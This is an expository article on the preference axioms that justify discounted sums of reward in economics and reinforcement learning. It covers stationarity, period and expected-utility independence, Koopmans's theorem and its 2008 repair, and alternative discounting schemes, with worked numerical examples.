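# Discounted sums of reward: the axioms behind them and the risk-sensitive alternatives

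## Rewards over time, lotteries and conditions on preferences

The discounted sum is the standard way to assign a single number to a sequence of outcomes over time. It scores each period's outcome, reduces the score by a fixed proportion for every period of delay, and adds up the results. Economists use it to compare plans of saving and consumption. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, computer scientists use it to define the agent's goal. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the sum's expected value, which is its average weighted by probability. Both the adding and the averaging require preferences to meet certain conditions, and rejecting one of them leads to a different formula, often one that includes an attitude to risk.

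### The objective in a three-step example

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions and two functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) writes the functions as P(s′|s, a), the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a), the reward for the step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the latest transition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

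Suppose an agent operates a machine for three steps. The machine starts out sound. Running it earns 10 when it is sound and 4 when it is worn, and a sound machine that runs has one chance in two of being worn at the next step. A worn machine stays worn until the agent services it. Servicing earns only 1 in that step but makes the machine sound for the next. The sequence of rewards, one per step, is a stream (economists speak of a consumption program). The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one trajectory,

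G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The table compares two policies at γ = 0.9. A careless agent always runs the machine; a careful one services it if it is worn at step 2.

| Machine | Probability | Careless: rewards | Return | Careful: rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 1/4 | 10, 10, 10 | 27.10 | 10, 10, 10 | 27.10 |
| Worn at step 3 | 1/4 | 10, 10, 4 | 22.24 | 10, 10, 4 | 22.24 |
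| Worn at step 2 | 1/2 | 10, 4, 4 | 16.84 | 10, 1, 10 | 19.00 |

The return is a random number, and the standard objective uses only its mean, which is 20.755 for the careless policy and 21.835 for the careful one. Which policy has the higher mean depends on γ. With a worn machine at step 2, continuing to run it is worth 4 + 4γ and servicing it is worth 1 + 10γ. These are equal at γ = 0.5, and at lower values of γ the agent does better to keep running the machine.

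There is a shorter route to the same numbers, the Bellman recursion:

V = r + γE[V′].

Here V is the value of the present state, V′ the value of the next one, and E the expected value. The calculation works backwards from step 3, where a sound machine is worth 10 and a worn one 4. At step 2 a sound machine is worth 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 16.3, and a worn one, which the agent services, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. At step 1 the value is 10 + 0.9 × (½ × 16.3 + ½ × 10) = 21.835, as before. The shortcut works because a return equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow on, and because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. When the probabilities are known, this method, called dynamic programming, gives the exact values. Reinforcement learning, as Rawat explains, solves the same equation from sampled transitions.

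### Samuelson's assumption and what a theorem adds to it

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted formula in 1937, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that he wanted a scale of utility on which differences would be meaningful. He proposed to watch how a person spreads a fixed sum of money over a period and to infer from the pattern how much utility each level of spending gives. This inference required the person to be maximising a discounted integral of utility (the sum in continuous time). Samuelson assumed this rather than deriving it from conditions on preferences, and he took the discount rate to be constant for simplicity. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, quote his remark that it is "completely arbitrary"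 to assume that people behave this way, and his disavowal of any link to welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

A bare assumption of this kind leaves a critic with little to examine except the formula as a whole. A representation theorem breaks the formula into conditions that can be examined separately. It starts from a ranking, meaning a set of judgements such as "this stream is at least as good as that one", and proves that the ranking meets the conditions exactly when some formula of a given shape reproduces it. In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) tidy up the theorem by which Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from stationarity and period independence. They argue that if the conditions themselves mentioned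 utility, the theorem would be a tautology, since one could just as well postulate the formula. Such a theorem also establishes how fully the ranking determines the formula. In theirs, the ranking fixes the discount factor completely and fixes utility up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Because the formula can hold only if every condition does, one clear violation of a condition is enough to rule it out.

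### Sure streams, lotteries and two kinds of utility

A ranking can cover sure streams, in which every outcome is certain, or lotteries over streams, in which each stream has a probability. The policies in the machine example produce lotteries. The two kinds of ranking constrain utility to different degrees.

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of sure streams, so any increasing transformation of it works equally well. For instance, the return G and its square G² order all the streams in the table identically. But two agents that rank sure streams identically can choose differently when a lottery is involved. For example, an agent might choose between the stream with return 22.24 for sure and a coin toss between the streams with returns 27.10 and 16.84. The mean return of the coin toss is 21.97, so an agent that maximises the mean of G takes the sure stream. The mean of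 G² is about 509 for the coin toss and 495 for the sure stream, so an agent that maximises the mean of G² takes the coin toss.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is a utility whose expected value puts lotteries in the right order. The expected-utility theorem states when one exists. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give it for lotteries over an agent's histories, that is, finite sequences of observations and actions. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". The conditions are:

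- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Expected-utility independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every third lottery C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.

A ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B. We can replace u only with au + b, where a > 0, so we can no longer square it.

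The theorem leaves open how u treats time. It assigns a utility to a whole history, which may favour variety, a rising profile or anything else. Utility can therefore become more than ordinal in two separate ways. One can add it up over periods, as Samuelson did, or average it over chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Fievet points out that the scale derived from choices under risk reflects an attitude to risk, whereas Samuelson's was meant to reflect how strongly people desire things. The expected discounted sum uses one function for both adding over periods and averaging over chances, and neither the expected-utility theorem nor any theorem about sure streams justifies that by itself.

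The certainty equivalent of a lottery X is the sure amount that an agent judges as good as X, and it reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Under expected utility, it is the amount x with u(x) = E[u(X)]. For the coin toss between 27.10 and 16.84, an agent with u(x) = x has a certainty equivalent of 21.97, the mean. With u(x) = √x, it falls to about 21.67. The shortfall of 0.30 is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to avoid the risk. With u(x) = x², the certainty equivalent rises to about 22.56.

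### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Much of the literature runs three conditions about time together. Let a be an outcome, let c and d be streams, and write (a, c) for the stream that begins with a and goes on with c. Consider three statements:

1. Today, (a, c) is at least as good as (a, d).
2. Today, c is at least as good as d, with both starting at once.
3. Tomorrow, after a, c is at least as good as d.

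Under stationarity, putting the same first outcome in front of two streams, and so delaying both by one period, never changes which the agent prefers, so statements 1 and 2 are equivalent. Under time invariance, the agent has the same preferences at every date when outcomes are timed from that date, so 2 and 3 are equivalent. Under time consistency, a plan that the agent judges best now is still best when its later steps arrive, so 1 and 3 are equivalent. Any two of these equivalences imply the third. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extended it to whole streams.

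Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency can each hold without the other two. Suppose the machine owner's discount factor is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.4 at step 2. She discounts at a constant rate at each step, so her preferences at each step are stationary, but she plans at step 1 to service a worn machine and at step 2 runs it instead. Millner and Heal quote Koopmans and his co-authors, who say that stationarity concerns only the ordering that guides present decisions and implies nothing about the ordering a period later. Present-biased preferences can satisfy time invariance alone. Someone who always prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, and always prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, has unchanging preferences but will overturn her own plan in week four. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example that satisfies only time consistency, in which a person's preferences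 about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity but she and her later self never disagree about that day. The essay concludes that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. That seems too strong for an agent to whom no date is special, but it is a fair warning against defending stationarity by appeal to consistency.

Groups are a less obvious case. Suppose two people with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5 share a stream of rewards and rank plans by a weighted sum of their two discounted sums. Millner and Heal prove that with fixed weights the group is time invariant but will reverse its plans. To be time consistent, the group must give up time invariance and multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period (rescaling so that the weights add up to one), which gives the patient member more and more influence.

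Halevy also measured the three conditions separately. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between an immediate payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different amount a week later. They also faced the same choice with the sooner payment four weeks away, and chose again four weeks later, when that payment had become immediate. Among the 117 students in the main analysis and 59 in a second experiment, more than half were time consistent, but only about three-quarters of the consistent ones were stationary. About half of the inconsistent ones had stationary preferences, so their preferences violated time invariance. Students in the main experiment knew that only one of the two sets of choices would count, which gave them a reason to choose alike both times as a hedge. The second experiment removed that reason and gave very similar results. Studies that collect choices only once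 and treat a reversal as a sign of future inconsistency assume time invariance. So does Fievet's statement that exponential discounting is necessary and sufficient for time consistency.

An agent with a fixed γ and a fixed reward function satisfies all three conditions, so textbook reinforcement learning has little need to separate them. The Bellman recursion still depends on time consistency, because V′ has to be both the value the agent assigns today to what follows and the quantity it will maximise tomorrow.

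### The conditions called independence

The word "independence" covers several conditions, and their similar names have caused confusion. Period independence means that trade-offs between some periods do not depend on what happens in the others. Frederick and colleagues call it consumption independence. In their example, whether a person prefers Italian or Thai food tonight must not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, call it conjoint independence and list preferential independence and strong separability among its other names.

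Expected-utility independence looks similar but has a different justification. A lottery delivers only one of its possible outcomes, so the outcomes cannot complement or spoil each other as a left shoe complements a right one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this argument without stating the condition. According to Fishburn and Wakker, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, and it first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. Samuelson hesitated to accept it until the words "mutually exclusive" convinced him that same year. The argument does not apply to time, because every period of a stream happens. Samuelson made this point in 1952, remarking that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow affects how he trades wine against milk today.

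A ranking can satisfy either condition and violate the other. A diner who dislikes repetition and maximises expected utility over whole weeks of meals violates only period independence. An agent that ranks sure streams by their discounted sum and lotteries by their worst possible return violates only expected-utility independence.

The remaining conditions involve both time periods and chance. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, considered outcomes with several attributes. He called one attribute risk independent of the others if the agent's aversion to risk in it, measured by −u″/u′, does not depend on the levels of the others. The certainty equivalent of a lottery on that attribute is then the same whatever those levels are. This definition applies only to smooth, increasing utilities of numbers, so Keeney restated it for attributes of any kind in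 terms of preferences over lotteries and renamed it utility independence. When the attributes are periods, the two terms mean the same thing. Keeney and Howard Raiffa made utility independence and the stronger additive independence standard in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

| Condition | Held fixed | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| Period independence | Sure outcomes in some periods, the same in both streams | Sure outcomes in the other periods |
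| Expected-utility independence | A third lottery, mixed into both options with the same probability | The lotteries that take up the rest of the probability |
| Risk independence | Sure outcomes in some periods | Lotteries over the other periods |
| Utility independence | Sure levels of some attributes, of any kind | Lotteries over the other attributes |
| Additive independence | The probabilities for each attribute taken singly | Which levels of the attributes occur together |

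In every row but the last, the condition is that the ranking of what varies stays the same when the fixed part changes. Additive independence, in the last row, requires indifference. For example, one coin toss might give either two good periods or two bad ones, while another gives either good-then-bad or bad-then-good. Each period has an even chance of being good in both lotteries, so additive independence requires the agent to find them equally attractive. Many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one good period, a preference called correlation aversion, which risk independence permits. The stronger condition gives a simpler formula. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, showed that indifference between suitable pairs of gambles makes utility a sum with one term per attribute.

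Timing indifference is a separate condition. An agent with timing indifference doesn't care when a chance event is resolved, provided that the distribution over streams is the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the third reward is 10 or 4, and the agent cannot act on the result. The agent then values a toss before step 1 and a toss just before step 3 equally. (If the agent could act on the result, it might sensibly prefer an early toss, because knowing the result could change the streams themselves.) None of the independence conditions in the table involves the date of resolution. A ranking of lotteries over streams cannot represent a preference for early or late news, since both arrangements are the same lottery. Anyone who starts from such a ranking, as Bowling and colleagues do with histories, therefore assumes timing indifference before stating any axioms.

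## How stationarity and period independence give a discounted sum

Sure streams contain no chance events, so the conditions about lotteries don't apply to them, and stationarity and period independence must produce the discounted sum on their own. The argument goes back to Tjalling Koopmans, who was studying impatience. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had held that people prefer to have future satisfactions sooner. Rather than assume this preference, Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, wrote down a few simple conditions on the utility of infinite streams, none of which mentions impatience, and worked out how much impatience they imply. The discounted sum was a by-product, though Bleichrodt and colleagues think it is the reason the paper became a classic.

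### Koopmans's postulates and the aggregator

Koopmans assumed that some utility function U represents the ranking of streams, and he stated his postulates for U. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, restate the main ones as conditions on the ranking itself. With (a, c) again standing for outcome a followed by stream c, the postulates are:

- Continuity: a small change in a stream makes only a small change in its utility. Koopmans measured the distance between two streams by the largest gap in any single period.
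- Sensitivity: for at least one stream, changing only the first outcome makes a difference.
- Limited independence: the ranking of (a, c) and (b, c) is the same for every continuation c, and the ranking of (a, c) and (a, d) is the same for every first outcome a.
- Stationarity: (a, c) is at least as good as (a, d) if and only if c is at least as good as d.
- Best and worst streams: some stream is at least as good as all the others, and some stream is at least as bad.

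The list is slightly redundant, because if stationarity holds for every first outcome, the ranking of (a, c) and (a, d) always matches that of c and d, so it cannot depend on a. Koopmans assumed stationarity for only one first outcome and used limited independence to extend it to the rest, which is equivalent. The infinite horizon matters because removing the first outcome from an infinite stream leaves another infinite stream, so both can appear in the same ranking.

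These postulates give a recursion. Becker and Boyd prove it in two steps. Fix one continuation c₀ and define u(a) = U(a, c₀). If u(a) = u(b), limited independence makes (a, c) and (b, c) equally good for every c, so the first outcome affects utility only through u(a). If U(c) = U(d), stationarity makes (a, c) and (a, d) equally good for every a, so the rest of the stream affects utility only through its own utility. There must then be a function W with

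U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = W(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

A utility function is recursive if it can be written as U(x₁, x₂, …) = W(x₁, U(x₂, x₃, …)), where W is called the aggregator. *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) treats the discounted sum as the special case in which the aggregator is u(x₁) + γU(x₂, x₃, …).

Other aggregators are easy to write down. In 1964 Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson used

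W(x, U) = (1/θ) ln(1 + βxᵑ + δU),

where x is consumption and the Greek letters are positive constants. An extra unit of future utility adds δ/[θ(1 + βxᵑ + δU)] to present utility. That amount falls as x or U rises, so people with better prospects discount more heavily. The resulting U has no explicit formula, although the aggregator takes one line.

Economists had practical reasons to let impatience vary with consumption. Becker and Boyd explain that, under the discounted sum, a consumer who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless that rate equals her rate of impatience. If households differ in their discount factors, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital. Neither result has to hold when impatience varies with consumption.

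The recursion is weaker than the postulates that imply it. For example, an agent that ranks streams by their worst outcome satisfies the recursion with W(x, U) = min(x, U), but it violates stationarity. If we add the same first outcome to two streams, and it is worse than any in either stream, the agent becomes indifferent between them even if it preferred one before.

### What the postulates imply about impatience

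Let a be a better outcome than b, and let c be the continuation that follows them. An impatient agent prefers (a, b, c) to (b, a, c). Koopmans proved that his postulates imply this preference "at least for certain broad classes of programs". Becker and Boyd call these classes zones of impatience, which are regions of values for u(a), u(b) and the utility of c.

Along the way he proved that if we keep putting the same block of outcomes in front of a stream, the utility approaches that of the block repeated forever, whatever the original stream was. This result is enough to find one of the zones. Let R be the stream a, b, a, b, … and S the stream b, a, b, a, ….

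R must be better than S. R is (a, S), which is better than (b, S), and S is (b, R). Suppose S were at least as good as R. Then S would also be better than (b, S). Since S is (b, R), stationarity would make R better than S, which contradicts the assumption.

Let c be any continuation that is no better than R and no worse than S. Then (a, b, c) is at least as good as c. If it were worse, stationarity would make c worse again with each further (a, b) put in front, and the utilities would move away from that of R, which they must approach. By the same reasoning, c is at least as good as (b, a, c). The three cannot all be equally good, because c would then be as good as both R and S. So the agent prefers (a, b, c) to (b, a, c).

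According to Becker and Boyd, Koopmans was surprised that his axioms implied impatience, because economists had regarded it as a fact of psychology. Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, writes that a utility function with all five properties must show positive time preference. That claim is stronger than Koopmans's theorem, which covers only the continuations within such zones.

In their 1964 paper, Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson looked for a result that would cover every stream. Under the discounted sum, delaying two streams by one period and putting the same outcome in front of both shrinks the gap between their utilities by exactly the factor γ. In general, the change in the gap depends on the utility scale, because utility here is only ordinal. They proved that every ranking that meets the postulates has at least one scale on which delay never widens the gap, a property they named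 time perspective.

Impartiality between periods is therefore hard to combine with the postulates. According to a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, no utility function over all streams is neutral about timing and also meets the other reasonable requirements. The paper recommends Frank Ramsey's 1928 method of defining a neutral utility function on a restricted set of eligible streams, chosen so that every feasible stream outside the set is clearly inferior.

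### Why stationarity is not enough

Consider an agent with

U(x₁, x₂, …) = v(x₁) + B(x₁)U(x₂, x₃, …).

Each outcome x contributes v(x) and sets the discount factor B(x) for everything after it. Epstein (1983) derived this form from axioms for uncertain streams. Stationarity holds whenever B is positive, because placing the same outcome a before two streams multiplies both utilities by B(a) and then adds v(a), which leaves their order unchanged.

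| Outcome | v | B | Utility of having it forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.8 | 10 |
| b | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 |
| z | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If z follows forever, two periods of a are worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and two periods of b are worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.85, so the agent prefers a. If b follows forever, two periods of a give 2 + 0.8 × (2 + 0.8 × 15) = 13.2, while two periods of b give 15, so the agent prefers b. Outcome a is more enjoyable but makes the agent care less about what follows, which lowers the total value only when something good follows. No discounted sum can produce this reversal, because the common continuation would add the same amount to both options.

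The example also violates limited independence. Even in the first period alone, the agent prefers a to b when the utility of the continuation is below 5 and prefers b when it is above 5. One might hope that all five postulates together would force a sum, but they do not. Becker and Boyd discuss a utility function due to Larry Epstein and J. Allan Hynes,

U(x₁, x₂, …) = −(k₁ + k₁k₂ + k₁k₂k₃ + …),

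where kₜ = e^(−u(xₜ)) is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for better outcomes. Its aggregator is −k₁(1 − U), where U is the utility of the continuation. If k may take any value from 0.3 to 0.8, the function satisfies every postulate on the list, and a better first outcome is an improvement whatever follows.

One stream begins with k = 0.3 and then 0.8, and another begins with 0.4 and then 0.5. If both continue with k = 0.5 forever, which has a utility of −1, they are worth −(0.3 + 0.24 × 2) = −0.78 and −(0.4 + 0.20 × 2) = −0.80, so the agent prefers the first. If both continue with k = 0.8 forever, which has a utility of −4, they are worth −1.5 and −1.4, so the agent prefers the second. Under limited independence, later periods cannot change how the agent ranks single outcomes, but they can still change trade-offs between two periods.

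### From trade-offs in two periods to a discounted sum

The missing condition concerns only the first two periods. It requires that

(a, b, c) is at least as good as (a′, b′, c) if and only if (a, b, d) is at least as good as (a′, b′, d),

for all outcomes a, b, a′, b′ and all continuations c and d. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, identify it as Koopmans's Postulate 3′a and point out that he gets from the recursion to the sum only by adding it. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it initial-tradeoff independence. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) has the same condition under the name of time separability, with stationarity beside it, as the starting point for a theory of uncertain streams.

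The condition covers only a small part of period independence, but stationarity extends it to all the other periods. Bleichrodt and colleagues give the full proof, which uses separable sets of periods. A set is separable if the ranking of what happens in those periods does not depend on what is held fixed in the others. The new condition makes {1, 2} separable. Adding the same outcome m to the front of each stream that the condition compares moves the trade-off to periods 2 and 3. By stationarity the ranking stays the same, whatever m is, so {2, 3} is separable. Repeating the step gives {3, 4}, {4, 5} and every later pair of neighbours.

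These pairs overlap, so we can apply a theorem that William Gorman proved in 1968. The theorem requires that every period matter to the agent, which sensitivity and stationarity together ensure. If two separable sets share some periods and neither contains the other, then their union is separable. So are the set of periods they share, the set of periods found only in the first, the set found only in the second, and the set found in exactly one of the two. For example, because {1, 2} and {2, 3} are separable, {1, 3} is too, which means the agent's trade-offs between today and the day after tomorrow do not depend on what happens tomorrow. Applying the theorem repeatedly along the chain of pairs shows that every set of periods is separable, which is full period independence.

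Gérard Debreu's theorem of 1960 turns full period independence into addition. If a continuous ranking covers all combinations of outcomes in three or more periods that matter, and every set of periods is separable, then some sum

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + V_T(x_T)

represents it. To see where the numbers come from, choose two outcomes in period 1, say p and a better outcome q, and use the difference between them as a yardstick. Suppose that moving from p to q in period 1 exactly makes up for moving from s down to r in period 2, and also for moving from t down to s. The steps from r to s and from s to t are then equally large. Without period independence, a yardstick taken from period 3 might disagree. With two periods there is no third period to check against, and any increasing function of the two outcomes satisfies separability, which is why the theorem needs three.

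Debreu's sum is nearly unique. We can add a constant to each function, and we can multiply all of them by one common positive number, but any other change would alter the ranking. This determines how the period functions are related. Choose the constants so that every V is zero at some reference outcome, and put the same first outcome in front of all streams. The outcome that used to contribute V₁(x₁) now contributes V₂(x₁), the next one contributes V₃(x₂), and so on. Because of stationarity the ranking has not changed, so the two sums

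V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … and V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + …

represent the same preferences. By uniqueness, one is a positive multiple of the other. Call the multiplier γ. Then V₂ = γV₁, V₃ = γV₂ and so on, and with u = V₁ the sum becomes u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ….

It remains to show that γ is less than 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues first consider streams that are constant from some period on. Let R(α) be the value of having outcome α forever. Since this means having α once and then having α forever from the next period,

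R(α) = u(α) + γR(α), or (1 − γ)R(α) = u(α).

If γ were 1, u would be zero for every outcome and the agent would be indifferent to everything. If γ were greater than 1, R(α) would have the opposite sign to u(α). Suppose γ = 2, and a day with cake has u = 1 while a day with bread has u = 0. Bread forever is worth 0. Cake for T days and bread ever after is worth 2ᵀ − 1, which is better than bread forever for any T. But cake forever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which is worse than bread forever. To exclude such preferences, we need a condition that prevents the remote future from overturning a ranking. Under that condition, γ lies between 0 and 1, and R(α) = u(α)/(1 − γ) is the ordinary discounted sum of a constant stream.

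This last step depends on the infinite horizon. For a problem with a finite number t of periods, such as the three-step machine, Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, restate stationarity as the requirement that the ranking of the first t − 1 periods with the last one fixed agree with the ranking of the last t − 1 periods with the first one fixed. The weights again form a geometric sequence, but γ could be 1 or more, because there is no infinite tail to rule those values out. Mongin and Pivato therefore assume impatience by requiring that, for some pair of neighbouring periods, having the better outcome first is an improvement. In a finite problem, impatience is an assumption about taste, as the economists before Koopmans thought.

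### The theorem of 2008 and the flaw it repairs

The theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues takes outcomes from a convex set of real vectors, such as amounts of one or more goods. (Other sets will do, provided that they are connected, so that one can move between any two outcomes without a jump.) The ranking covers a set F of streams, and F must include every stream that is constant from some period on. The theorem states that the following are equivalent:

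1. There are a continuous, non-constant function u and a number γ with 0 < γ < 1 such that the discounted sum of u is finite for every stream in F and represents the ranking.
2. The ranking has these properties:
   - It is complete and transitive.
   - It is sensitive to the first period.
   - For each T, it is continuous on the set of streams that are constant after period T.
   - Constant-equivalence: every stream in F is exactly as good as some constant stream.
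   - Tail robustness: if a stream is better than having β forever, it is still better when β replaces everything after period T, for all sufficiently large T. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".
   - It satisfies initial-tradeoff independence.
   - It satisfies stationarity.

The ranking determines γ uniquely and u up to the choice of zero and unit. The conditions imply impatience and monotonicity, so neither needs to be assumed separately.

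Constant-equivalence and tail robustness repair a flaw in Koopmans's analysis, which requires the utility function u to be bounded. Koopmans assumed that the ranking covers all streams and that there is a best and a worst stream. Together, these assumptions limit how good or bad a single outcome can be. He speculated about dropping the second assumption to allow unbounded utility, but Bleichrodt and colleagues show that his other assumptions bound utility anyway.

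Suppose that outcomes are nonnegative sums of money, that more is always better, and that a discounted sum ranks every stream for which the sum is finite. If u(x) = x and γ = 0.9, the stream 1, 1.2, 1.44, … has an infinite sum, because its discounted terms grow by 8 per cent each period. Every stream with an infinite sum must be better than every stream with a finite one. Koopmans also assumed that the utilities of all streams fill an interval. The finite-sum streams would then fill the lower part of this interval and the infinite-sum streams the upper part. But there is no best finite-sum stream, since a higher first outcome improves any of them, and no worst infinite-sum stream, since slightly lowering one positive outcome makes the stream worse and leaves its sum infinite. The point that divides the interval would therefore belong to neither part, which is impossible. So no stream can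 have an infinite sum, and this requires u to be bounded.

Ranking fewer streams fixes this problem. Restricting the ranking to streams with a finite discounted sum would make the theorem circular, but constant-equivalence and tail robustness select the same streams using only preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues illustrate this with an economy in which consumption can grow by a factor of g each period. If multiplying all consumption by a constant never changes a preference, then u(x) = xˢ for some s > 0, and tail robustness holds exactly when γgˢ < 1, meaning that discounting outpaces the growth of utility. With growth of 3 per cent and s = 1, γ must be below about 0.971.

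### Habit and complementarity between periods

Because the discounted sum follows from the axioms, anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. John Hicks argued in 1965 against period independence. He thought that successive periods complement each other, so how much someone would give up now for more consumption in period T should depend on what she plans to consume just before and just after T. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey held in 1984 that the only reason to study the sum was that it is easy to work with. Becker and Boyd, who report both views, propose recursive utility as a remedy because it lets the weight on period T vary with outcomes in other periods.

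The aggregator lets present outcomes change how much the future matters relative to the present, but not which future is better, so it does not solve the problem of habit formation. Mongin and Pivato single out habit as a worrying objection to adding over time, since consuming some goods today affects how much one enjoys them tomorrow. A diner whose choice between Italian and Thai food depends on her previous meal violates period independence and also stationarity, which requires that a common first outcome not affect the ranking of what follows.

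The usual reply is to redescribe the outcomes. If tomorrow's outcome is "Thai after Italian" instead of "Thai", it includes the relevant history, and the value of each such outcome may again be independent of the rest. Mongin and Pivato note that redescription can sometimes make attributes independent, and computer scientists do something similar when they enlarge an agent's state.

But redescription undermines the theorem's assumptions. Debreu and Gorman both assume that any outcome can occur in any period, whatever occurs in the other periods. After redescription this fails, because "Thai after Italian" cannot follow a Thai meal. Stationarity is also harder to apply, because we can no longer put an arbitrary first outcome in front of a stream whose next outcome already specifies what came before it. The ranking must either cover impossible streams or omit many of the comparisons the proof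 depends on. Mongin and Pivato prove an additive theorem that does not need all combinations to be possible. This helps when production or wear links the periods, but the theorem still requires quantities that can vary a little in each coordinate independently. A record of yesterday's meal inside today's outcome cannot vary in this way.

The other drawback of redescribing outcomes is that period independence may no longer rule anything out. If we may add any part of the history to an outcome, we can explain away every violation, and in the extreme a single period's outcome contains the whole stream. Mongin and Pivato raise a related concern that merging several attributes into one is sometimes ill-judged, because it puts into the definitions some of the assumptions that should be stated as axioms. Redescription is most convincing when a short, fixed list of facts about the past is enough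 and we can say in advance which facts belong on it.

A different objection to period independence comes from ethics. Asheim and colleagues let each period stand for a generation and each number for its well-being. They suggest that one might reasonably judge 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, … better than 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, … but not judge 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, … better than 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …. In the first comparison, the interests of the two worst-off generations conflict, whereas in the second, the worst-off generation loses so that the best-off can gain. Period independence requires the same verdict in both cases because they differ only in the continuation that the two streams share.

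They propose a recursive alternative in which the present counts only if it is worse off than the future. One version has the aggregator

W(u, U) = (1 − γ)u + γU if u < U, and W(u, U) = U otherwise.

With γ = 0.9 it gives 4.51 against 4.43 for the first pair of streams and 1.9 against 2 for the second, which matches the suggested judgements. The discounted sum is 0.8 higher for the stream that begins 1, 4 in both comparisons. Asheim and colleagues also think that a sacrifice by a present generation that is better off than all later ones cannot be a change for the worse if every later generation gains and the present one remains better off than they are. Going from 10, 1, 1, … to 5, 1.1, 1.1, … is such a sacrifice, but at γ = 0.9 it lowers the discounted sum from 19 to 14.9. They prove that their principle is incompatible with Koopmans's conditions, and that giving up the two-period condition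 is one way to accommodate it. The argument is strong where different people live in different periods, but weaker for a single agent that receives all the rewards itself and might accept a bad period for the sake of a good one whatever comes later.

### Dropping one condition at a time

People's choices appear to violate stationarity more often than the other conditions. If we drop it and keep period independence for all periods, we still get a weighted sum, but the weights can be any that keep the sum finite. In *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015), adding stationarity to the other axioms makes the discount weights powers of a single number. Hyperbolic discounting uses weights such as 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t periods. With k = 0.25 these are 1, 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57, so each further period of delay reduces the weight by a smaller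 proportion. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson popularised in 1997, multiplies the weight of every period after the first by an extra factor β < 1. With β = 0.7, γ = 0.95 and u(x) = x, it reproduces the present-biased choices between $100 and $110 described earlier. $110 next period is worth only about 73 now, less than $100 now, but if both payments move back by one period, the $100 is worth 66.5 and the $110 about 69.5. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that weaker versions of stationarity characterise both families.

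Continuity limits how much the far future can count. Diamond showed in 1965 that no utility function can treat all periods alike, increase whenever any one outcome improves, and be continuous in the sense that two streams are close when they are close in finitely many periods. Koopmans's continuity is less demanding, since streams are close only when they are close in every period, but it also excludes some rules that favour the future. An agent might compare the outcomes that two streams eventually settle into and use the discounted sum only to break ties. This rule satisfies stationarity, sensitivity and period independence, but it is not continuous. It prefers 0 for a century and 1 + ε ever after to a constant 1, however small ε is, but prefers the constant 1 when ε is zero. Adding the long-run outcome to the discounted sum instead would restore continuity but violate stationarity, because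 a delay shrinks the sum and not the long-run outcome.

| Condition dropped | A ranking that then becomes possible | How it differs from the discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | u(x₁) + β[γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …], with β < 1 | A delay from now to the next period costs more than the same delay later |
| Period independence | v(x₁) + B(x₁)U(x₂, x₃, …) | The choice between two early periods of a and two of b depends on what follows |
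| Continuity, including constant-equivalence and tail robustness | The eventual outcome decides, and the discounted sum breaks ties | Any permanent gain outweighs any temporary loss |
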